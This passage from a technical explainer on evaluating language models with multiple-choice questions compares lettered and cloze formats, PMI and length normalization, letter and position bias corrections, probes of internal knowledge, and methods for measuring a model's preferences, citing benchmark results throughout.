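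Prompts that omit the question help separate its effect from that of the list. On MMLU, with no solved examples, listing the options without the question raised the average probability mass on them from about 0 to 67 percent. Accuracy was between 24 and 30 percent with or without the list, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Adding the question to the list then raised the mass by 3 percentage points and accuracy by 12. The question mostly affects how probability is divided among the options, since the list has already moved much of it onto them.

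These are the MMLU results with one solved example. "Winner safe" is the share of questions on which the bound rules out any effect of competition:

| Model | Mass, question only | Mass, lettered | Winner safe, lettered | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, lettered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2.5% | 97.9% | 78.3% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| curie | 2.6% | 98.5% | 78.8% | 34.2% | 26.4% |
| davinci | 4.4% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
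| davinci-instruct-beta | 3.4% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 38.1% | 40.1% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3.4% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 34.2% | 54.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 47.5% | 65.3% |

With only the question in the prompt, the winner was safe from competition on less than 4 percent of the questions for every model. Adding lettered options to the prompt nearly eliminated the possible effect of competition, but accuracy improved a lot for only two models and fell almost to the level of guessing for OPT 30B and curie. The drop was larger on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20 percent right. With eight solved examples, OPT 30B got 64.0 percent right from the question alone and 20.8 percent with lettered options. Even davinci fell from 71.3 to 53.7 percent.

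Across prompts, mass and accuracy had a negative rank correlation for curie and OPT 30B on all three benchmarks, from −0.42 to −0.91. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, the correlation was positive, from 0.86 to 1.00. For the two davinci models, the sign depended on the benchmark.

A high mass on the letters therefore shows that the model predicts a letter next, but not that it can match the right option to its letter, which OPT 30B and curie evidently couldn't do. The bound can't detect this problem, since a model that answers "A" to every question with probability 1 always passes the test. A safe winner in the lettered format also may not be the answer the model favored without the list, because changing the prompt changes all the probabilities.

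All six models date from early 2023 or before, so their accuracies are weak evidence about current systems. Small models can learn the format, as Sood and Savelka's did when trained to pick letters. Without such training, the format can still be a poor measure of a small model's progress. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) compared both formats during the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter base model and found the cloze format more reliable for tracking improvement.

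### Subtracting the prior when the options are visible

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested domain-conditional PMI in every format. These are results for their two most accurate models with eight solved examples:

| Benchmark | Model | Question only, raw | Question only, PMI | Lettered, raw | Lettered, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.9% | 40.4% | 55.8% | 39.7% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 52.1% | 57.2% | 67.4% | 53.2% |
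| CommonsenseQA | FLAN-T5 XXL | 71.6% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 68.8% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 77.4% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA | FLAN-T5 XXL | 35.8% | 61.4% | 84.2% | 72.8% |
| | text-davinci-003 | 46.0% | 68.0% | 83.6% | 82.6% |

PMI helped in all six cases when the prompt hid the options and hurt in all six when it showed them with letters. For these models, raw letter scores were also better than PMI on the question alone. (FLAN-T5's training included CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, so its results there are probably too high.)

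When a prompt lists the options and the evaluator scores their full text, PMI may correct for a disadvantage that the list has already removed. Suppose a model gives the listed options "iron" and "basalt" probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10. After a generic prompt with no list, their probabilities might be 0.001 and 0.00001. The ratios are 800 and 10,000, so PMI picks "basalt". PMI raises its score because the word is rare after the generic prompt, even though that rarity no longer lowers its probability when the prompt lists it.

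Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by putting the options in the generic prompt too, but this gave worse results than the ordinary generic prompt, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. They recommend hiding the options and using PMI for base models, and using lettered options with raw scores for instruction-tuned models. Their advice for base models is doubtful for newer ones, some of which handle lettered options well.

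### Preferences for letters and positions

Scoring letters brings in a new bias, because a model may favor certain letters whatever the options say. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three benchmarks. In one experiment they moved every correct MMLU answer to the same letter:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
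|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

When all the correct answers were moved to option A, Llama 30B scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it was 14 points behind with the options in their original order. The preferred letter differed between models, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data.

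#### Is it the letter or the place?

The option labeled A usually comes first, so a preference for A could be a preference for the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labeled C, and by removing the letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions of the correct answer was 5.5 points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They conclude that the letters are a main cause of the preference, although several other models kept a strong position preference without them.

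*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) found the shuffling test inconclusive because its effect varied widely between models. Replacing the letters with rare symbols didn't remove the bias, but changed it unpredictably. In long lists, position seems to matter more. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options and found that most models' picks were concentrated near the front, even when the numbering ran backwards.

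Removing the letters is not a good general solution. Zheng and colleagues report that it usually lowered accuracy, since the evaluator has to go back to comparing the full text of the options. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022), an earlier comparison, also favored lettered prompts over cloze prompts.

#### Dividing out the letter preference

Another solution is to keep the letters and estimate the preference. The method that Zheng and colleagues propose, PriDe, assumes that a letter's probability is proportional to the model's preference for the letter times its preference for the option's content. The evaluator takes a small sample of questions, perhaps 5 percent, and rotates the options so that each one appears once at every letter. With *K* options, the estimated preference for a letter is

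$$P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{rotations}} \log P(\text{letter} \mid \text{rotation})\right)$$

Each letter has held every option once, so the options' contents cancel out of the comparison between letters. The evaluator averages the estimates over the sample and divides the letter probabilities on all other questions by these averages.

Suppose the options are "iron" and "basalt". When iron is option A, a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. When iron is option B, it gives each letter 0.5. The geometric mean of each letter's two probabilities is 0.63 for A and 0.32 for B, so the model is biased toward A by 2 to 1. Dividing each letter's probability by its geometric mean, then rescaling so the two sum to 1, gives iron two-thirds of the probability in both orders.

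Like contextual calibration, PriDe divides by a baseline, but it estimates the baseline from real questions instead of a content-free prompt. The questions don't have to be labeled with correct answers.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared this correction with another one on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The alternative asks each question twice, once with the options reversed, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. These are averages for questions with at least three options. The range is the difference between the best and worst accuracy when all correct answers are at one letter:

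| Correction | Range | Model pairs that change rank with option order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always answered wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversed order | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversed order | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two corrections narrow the range by similar amounts but work differently. With PriDe, the answers that change are less concentrated on the favored letters, but about as many questions change answer when the options are reordered. Reversing the order removes about a third of these changes, partly because the model now picks the same wrong option every time, so a consistent answer is not necessarily correct.

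Answers changed mostly on questions where the top two options were close in probability. A preference for a letter gives an option a small advantage, so it can change which option ranks first only if the gap is small enough.

The effect is often smaller in larger and newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the same range on MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, using written answers instead of probabilities. Without reasoning or solved examples, the range was 15.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They conclude that scale substantially reduces the bias, but the trend is uneven: the range was 6.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 12.1 for the 235-billion-parameter one. Asking the models to think step by step brought the range to about 5 points or less for all eight models in English. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 still had a range of 20.8 points with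 this prompt.

### Recognizing an answer is a different task

Accuracy in the lettered format doesn't show how often a model would give the answer without seeing the options. Like a person, a model might pick "iron" from a list of four even if it couldn't name the material that makes up most of Earth's core. It can also use the list to rule out wrong options or find the odd one out, as with the paraphrased false answers in TruthfulQA.

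Listing the options also forces the model to choose among them. In October 2026, *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return probabilities for a supplied list of options instead of writing text. They were Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. The models had to choose software tools for a request (MetaTool), passages that support an answer (HotpotQA) and the articles of a human rights convention that a case violates (ECtHR).

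When Munot removed every correct option, Jev and d1 still answered every list, and their top option had an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and task. Listing the options lets the evaluator add "none of the above". When the other options were random, the three models chose it at least 93 percent of the time, but on court cases with no violation among the listed articles, they chose it only 7 to 37 percent of the time.

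### When several options are correct

Listing the options stops unlisted wordings from taking probability away, but the listed options can still compete with each other. If two are correct, their probabilities can add up to at most 1, so an even split would give each about 0.5. On lists with two or more correct options, Munot found that the probabilities of the most and least likely correct options differed by 55 to 74 percentage points on average.

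One HotpotQA question asks which of two tennis players is older, and the list contains ten passages. Answering the question requires both players' birth dates, which are in separate passages. All three models gave one of these passages a probability above 0.90 and the other a probability below 0.10.

Some of this inequality may be reasonable, because one correct option can be more relevant than another. To rule that out, Munot gave the models five identical copies of a correct option, each with a random label, and rotated them through all five positions. An even split would give each copy 0.20. These are the average gaps between the highest and lowest copy, in percentage points:

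| Task | Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tools (MetaTool) | 18 | 77 | 79 |
| Supporting passages (HotpotQA) | 26 | 69 | 75 |
| Violated articles (ECtHR) | 17 | 37 | 51 |

The d1 and Luna models chose the first copy in 76 to 98 percent of their answers. When a list had only one correct tool, moving it from first to tenth place changed d1's accuracy by just 4 points. Position apparently matters much more when the options give no reason to prefer one.

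These are not ordinary generative language models, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to letter probabilities. But the result shows that a model can give a listed option a low probability without treating it as wrong. When Munot removed the highest-scoring correct option, the average probability of the next correct one rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71.

If two options express the same answer, an evaluator can add their probabilities, just as one can add the probabilities of different wordings of an answer in the cloze format. If they are different correct answers, the evaluator might try to select both with a probability threshold. For lists of ten options, the best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, and they selected exactly the correct options in only 34 to 64 percent of cases. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option avoids dividing the probability between them,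 but it did worse than the list in eight of the nine combinations of model and task.

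## Which score answers which question about a model?

Published results for the same model on the same benchmark can differ by more than 20 points, partly because evaluators score answers differently. Gu and colleagues collected published accuracies on ARC-Challenge. These are some of them, in percent:

| Model | Cloze, per character, 25 examples | Cloze, per character, no examples | Cloze, PMI, no examples | Lettered, 25 examples |
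|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 47.7 | 42.6 | 46.5 | |
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | 47.5 | |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | | | 78.6 |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B are less than a point apart in the first column and 11 points apart in the last. The two middle columns use cloze prompts without solved examples, so the main known difference between them is the PMI correction. The three models score 2.6 to 5.1 points higher with PMI, and Falcon moves from just behind MPT to ahead of it. The prompts may also have differed, since developers don't always document them fully.

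Different scoring rules can also favor different answers to the same item. In the board game task described earlier, Huynh scored every option with the raw score, the per-token average and PMI, and reports that the rules favored the same option only 58.0 and 63.4 percent of the time. The paper doesn't specify which two of the three possible pairs of rules these figures describe. PMI was the primary rule, so the figures most likely compare PMI with each of the other two. If so, switching from PMI to another rule changed about four picks in ten.

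Huynh's conclusions about whole models depended less on the scoring rule. For five of the seven models, the test of whether the picks differed from random ones gave the same result under all three rules. For Qwen3 0.6B and OLMo 2 7B, the picks differed significantly from random under the other two rules but not under PMI.

Which rule to use depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### Comparing models or training runs

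Comparing models requires using the same procedure for all of them, so *OLMES* fixes the prompts, five solved examples and one scoring rule for each benchmark.

Gu and colleagues chose the rules mainly by accuracy. They scored 15 base models in the cloze format and counted how often each rule did best. Per-character scoring was best for all 15 models on HellaSwag and for 13 on ARC-Easy, while PMI was best for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for 10 on ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, PMI was best for eight models and per-character scoring for seven, but they chose per-character scoring because it takes less computation. On average, using one rule per benchmark gave accuracy within about 1 point of using each model's best rule.

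The choice of format matters more. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models were close to chance in the lettered format but above it in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7 percent in the lettered format and 69.0 percent in the cloze format. The format that gives a model its higher score can also change during training. One version of OLMo 7B was at chance on lettered MMLU questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, after which its lettered results overtook its cloze results.

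*OLMES* tests each model in both a lettered format, which shows the answer options, and a cloze format, which doesn't, and keeps the better score. This suits models of very different strength, but the scores being compared can come from two different tasks. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 3 8B's 79.3 percent comes from the lettered format and Falcon 7B's 49.7 percent from the cloze format, so part of the 30-point gap may come from seeing the options.

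High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a score is useful for comparing models. Qian and colleagues tested the 26 two-billion-parameter models mentioned earlier at 11 stages of training, on 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They considered a scoring setup good if its scores rose as training continued, exceeded chance by a wide margin relative to their noise, and ranked the models consistently from one stage to the next.

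In one example, two setups ranked 12 of the 15 possible pairs of six Norwegian models in opposite order. This gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means fully reversed ones. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web collection, came first under one setup and last under the other.

This example doesn't isolate the effect of normalization, because the setups differed in five ways. One used cloze prompts, raw scores and accuracy, while the other used lettered prompts, per-character scores and the probability of the correct answer. They also rescaled and averaged the task results differently. Per-character scoring can hardly have mattered in the second setup, since all the letters have the same length. Measuring the probability of the correct letter may have mattered more, because a small model that can only guess still scores higher if it gives more probability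 to letters in general. The second setup may therefore partly rank the models by how well they have learned the format.

Qian and colleagues compared pairs of setups that differed only in normalization. Per-character scoring won 55 percent of its comparisons, averaged over the three criteria. PMI won 66 percent of its comparisons on separation from chance, but only 18 percent on whether scores rose with training. For three larger models (OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B), PMI's win rate on separation from chance fell to 17 percent. These win rates don't measure how far the scores were from chance.

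The PMI results may not apply to the domain-conditional version, because Qian and colleagues measured each answer's prior after an empty prompt. Holtzman and colleagues had found such estimates unreliable for GPT-2 and GPT-3. The PMI results also cover only five of the Spanish tasks and none of the French tests.

Other choices made a larger difference. These are win rates for how to measure success and how to format the question:

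| Choice | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |

Developers who compare small models early in training should therefore use cloze prompts and track the probability of the correct answer. Accuracy and lettered questions become more informative as models improve, although the evidence for this comes from only three larger models.

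Qian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the models, so their criteria can't establish that a setup measures the right thing. For example, the probability of an answer's text likely rises during training even with the question withheld, because the model is learning the language. They also found that a setup can look better for purely statistical reasons. Keeping the best result from several prompts increased the separation from chance, but the best result exceeds the average even when a model guesses. Keeping the best result already added 3.0 points of accuracy at the first stage of training, when the models had learned little.

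None of these setups removes the advantage of a model whose training text is worded more like the listed answers than another model's. Paraphrasing the answers, as in ParaEval, is a useful additional check.

### Predicting what a model will say

A string's raw score is the exact probability that the model's response begins with that string, but only if the prompt is the same and the response is sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. The score can mislead an evaluator who wants to know which option the model will eventually choose.

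*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistencies in the evaluation of language models on multiple-choice questions. One possible inconsistency is that the letter with the highest log-probability differs from the option given in the model's written response.

The most probable letter at the start of a response can differ from the answer the model writes, because a free response may not begin with a letter. If the model would usually start with "Let's look at each option", the letter probabilities describe a response it would rarely give. When all the letters together have a probability of 2 percent, their ranking is weak evidence of the choice the model makes 50 words later. A prescribed format moves the choice to the beginning of the response, where the evaluator measures it.

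Scoring the full text of each option has a similar problem. *Eliminating Discriminative Shortcuts in Multiple Choice Evaluations with Answer Matching* proposes *answer matching*, in which a model writes an answer without seeing the options and a second model compares it with a reference answer. *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, a forum post about answer matching, compares it with several multiple-choice variants on mathematics problems, including one called MC-Cloze. Variants that didn't require the model to choose between options had about the same accuracy as written answers. But on individual problems, all the multiple-choice variants agreed poorly with a direct check of the answers. Two methods can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many problems, because each can mark 60 out of 100 answers correct with as few as 20 marked correct by both.

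The model's output also depends on how the developer generates text. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable next token, which may not produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "Boston" 0.3. After "New", it gives "York" 0.5 and "Orleans" 0.4. Greedy decoding produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.25, although "Boston" has 0.3.

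In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found a small effect of this kind. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. On average, greedy decoding was right 21.2 percent of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest raw score was right 22.3 percent of the time. Picking a sampled answer at random was right only 13.3 percent of the time, so a prediction of what a model will say has to specify the decoding method.

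A model's wrong choices in a multiple-choice test may not predict its mistakes elsewhere either. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without visible options, and reports that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the model's actual mistake.

The most direct way to predict a model's answers is to sample them under the conditions of interest. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, takes a model's choice from a structured response because first-token probabilities are brittle. Raw scores are still useful for responses too rare to sample.

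### Estimating what a model knows

A model may have learned a fact that it rarely states. To measure such knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one. They define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Each correct wording counts separately, so the share reaches 100% only if both "NYC" and "New York City" outscore every wrong answer.

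They compared four ways of scoring an answer: the raw score, the per-token average, the model's own judgment, and a *probe*. The model's own judgment was measured as the probability of "True" when the prompt contains the answer and asks whether it is correct. The probe was a simple classifier, trained on separate questions with known answers, that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is correct.

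In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Raw probability | Per token | Own judgment | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
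| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Length normalization made the ranking slightly worse by moving "BMW Group" above "Volvo". The model's own judgment was better but tied "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group". Only the probe put both correct answers on top.

The probe also ranked the most pairs correctly for each of the three models on all four types of fact (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors). The model's own judgment always came second, and the probe's relative lead over it averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 samples.

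Raw scores understate what the model knows partly because they depend on wording. The exact reference answer was missing from the samples for 64 percent of the questions, but all the sampled answers were wrong for only 56 percent. In the other cases, about 8 percent of the questions, the model gave the correct answer only in different words. Sometimes a paraphrase of the correct answer scored higher than every wrong answer, but the reference wording did not. Wording probably explains less of the probe's lead over the model's own judgment, because both assess an answer that is already in the prompt.

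A stronger objection is that the probe had labeled training data and the other scores did not. A fairer test would train a second classifier on the output probabilities alone, including PMI and the totals for several wordings. If the probe still did better, that would be stronger evidence that the model contains knowledge its output probabilities don't reveal. Even then, the result would show only that the activations contain information about correctness, not that the model uses it when it answers.

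*LUMOS* makes a related comparison with OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. These are the results for multiple-choice questions on academic material that the models had encountered in training, without solved examples:

| Model size | Accuracy | Per-token probability | Judging its own answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.5% | 63.2% | 28.0% | 80.2% |
| 13B | 79.8% | 29.7% | 62.5% | 76.2% |
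| 32B | 83.0% | 57.1% | 83.8% | 71.3% |

Accuracy rises with model size, but per-token probability falls by more than half and then partly recovers. The smallest model would seem to know the most if models were compared by that score. Per-token probability is therefore a poor way to compare how much models know, even within the same family.

The smallest model's judgments of its own answers look more like a bias than knowledge. If it called every answer wrong, 24.5 percent of its judgments would be correct, close to the actual 28.0 percent. On questions about events after its training, it answered 33.9 percent correctly, so calling every answer wrong would make 66.1 percent of its judgments correct, compared with the actual 61.3 percent. An evaluator who uses such judgments should therefore first check how often the model accepts answers known to be right and how often it accepts answers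 known to be wrong.

*LUMOS* also reports that models encode rare facts with 84 percent separability but express them only 54 percent of the time. The 30-point difference is hard to interpret as an amount of hidden knowledge because guessing scores about 50 percent when a classifier separates two categories, but less on a multiple-choice test with more than two options.

### Measuring a preference

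A question about a model's preferences has no answer key, so an evaluator can't choose the scoring rule that gets the most answers right. The evaluator has to design the test to remove the effects of wording and length instead.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model prefers a guaranteed $50 or an even chance of winning $100, and scores the options "the safe $50" and "a coin toss for $100". As with "U.S. of A." and "Canada", each raw score depends on both the answer's probability and its wording share, the fraction of that probability that goes to the exact wording scored. If the model favors the gamble by 2 to 1, but the wording share is 20 percent for "the safe $50" and 4 percent for "a coin toss for $100", the raw scores favor the safe option by 2.5 to 1.

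The researcher should start with *matched wordings*, which have the same structure and about the same number of tokens, such as "take the certain $50" and "take the uncertain $100". Matching reduces the effect of length, but one phrase can still be more common than the other, so it helps to use several matched pairs and check that they give similar results. The researcher can also mix the styles, giving first one option and then the other a shorter or more casual wording. If the model favors whichever option has that wording, the result mainly reflects style.

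*Swapped phrasings* go further by giving each option the other's wording. One prompt can call the certain $50 "plan Red" and the gamble "plan Blue", and a second can reverse the names. Suppose "Red" scores 1.2 higher than "Blue" when it means the certain $50, and 0.4 higher when it means the gamble. The certain $50 is ahead by 1.2 in the first version and behind by 0.4 in the second, so it leads by 0.4 on average, or about 1.5 to 1. The remaining 0.8 of its lead in the first version is a preference for the word "Red". If the prompt lists the plans, the researcher should also reverse their order.

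This calculation assumes that the model's preference for a name is the same in both versions and that the model connects the names with the plans. Huynh found that models can fail to connect lettered options with what they stand for. In 11 of 32 combinations of model, menu and label style, the model picked the same letter every time. In a test with swapped names, a model like that could appear to have no preference between the plans. A control question with an obvious answer, such as a choice between $50 and nothing, can reveal the problem.

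A *neutral prompt* omits the information that should affect the model's choice, to measure how probable each wording is without it. Huynh first used a neutral prompt without the menu of options, but replaced it because the options' probabilities depend on which options the menu lists and how many there are. The final version kept the menu in the same order and removed only the content of the item.

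Subtracting this baseline can remove part of the preference a researcher wants to measure, because a model that generally prefers safe options may favor them after the neutral prompt too. As with the high prior for the United States, PMI can then pick the gamble even if the safe option is much more probable after the real question. A researcher interested in the overall preference should rely more on swapped phrasings.

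Researchers should choose the primary scoring rule before seeing the results, and also report the others. Huynh did this and labeled findings that held under only some of the rules. Researchers should give very small score differences little weight under any rule. In Huynh's tests, numerical rounding alone could change a raw score by about 0.24, depending on how many prompts the computer processed together.

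Consistent choices are not enough to establish a preference. If a model picks one option 93 percent of the time regardless of the question, its picks will match about 87 percent of the time when the order of the options changes. Huynh therefore subtracted the agreement expected from how often each model picked each option overall. The remaining consistency correlated only weakly (0.30) with how far the picks were from random on the measure of interest. A model can respond reliably to a feature of the question that the researcher didn't intend to test.

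Finally, the researcher should sample written answers from the model and classify them by meaning, with a category for refusals and for answers that express no preference. If the safe option outscores the alternative by 4 to 1 but most written answers decline to choose, the scores describe a choice the model rarely makes. Small samples can reveal only large differences between the scores and the written answers. With 100 answers and a true split of 60 to 40, the observed share of the more common answer will usually fall between 50 and 70 percent.

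### Why a corrected score is not a degree of belief

A degree of belief is how likely someone takes a claim to be true. It shouldn't depend on how the claim is worded, and the degrees of belief in competing answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. Corrected scores can violate both conditions.

A score can rank answers well without its value being a sensible level of confidence. In the Volvo example, the per-token scores of the six answers add up to about 1.18, and Qian and colleagues point out that PMI can produce a score above 1 for a single answer. The model's own judgment gives "BMW" 0.941 and "Volvo" 0.926, although these are rival answers. The probe orders every pair correctly but gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, although both count as correct.

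Rescaling the scores so that they add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two options are each 20 characters long and have raw scores of −10 and −14. Rescaling their probabilities gives the first option 98 percent. Rescaling the per-character scores, −0.5 and −0.7, in the same way gives it only 55 percent. The options have the same length, so there was no length bias to remove, and the ranking is unchanged. The apparent confidence fell only because the correction divided the gap between the scores by 20.

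An evaluator can still learn what a score implies about accuracy by checking it against questions with known answers. If answers that score around 0.55 are right 90 percent of the time, 90 percent is a reasonable estimate for similar questions. That estimate is the evaluator's confidence in the answer, based on the model's past results, and it may not hold for harder questions or another model. Evaluators can't run this check on preferences, because preferences have no correct answers to count.
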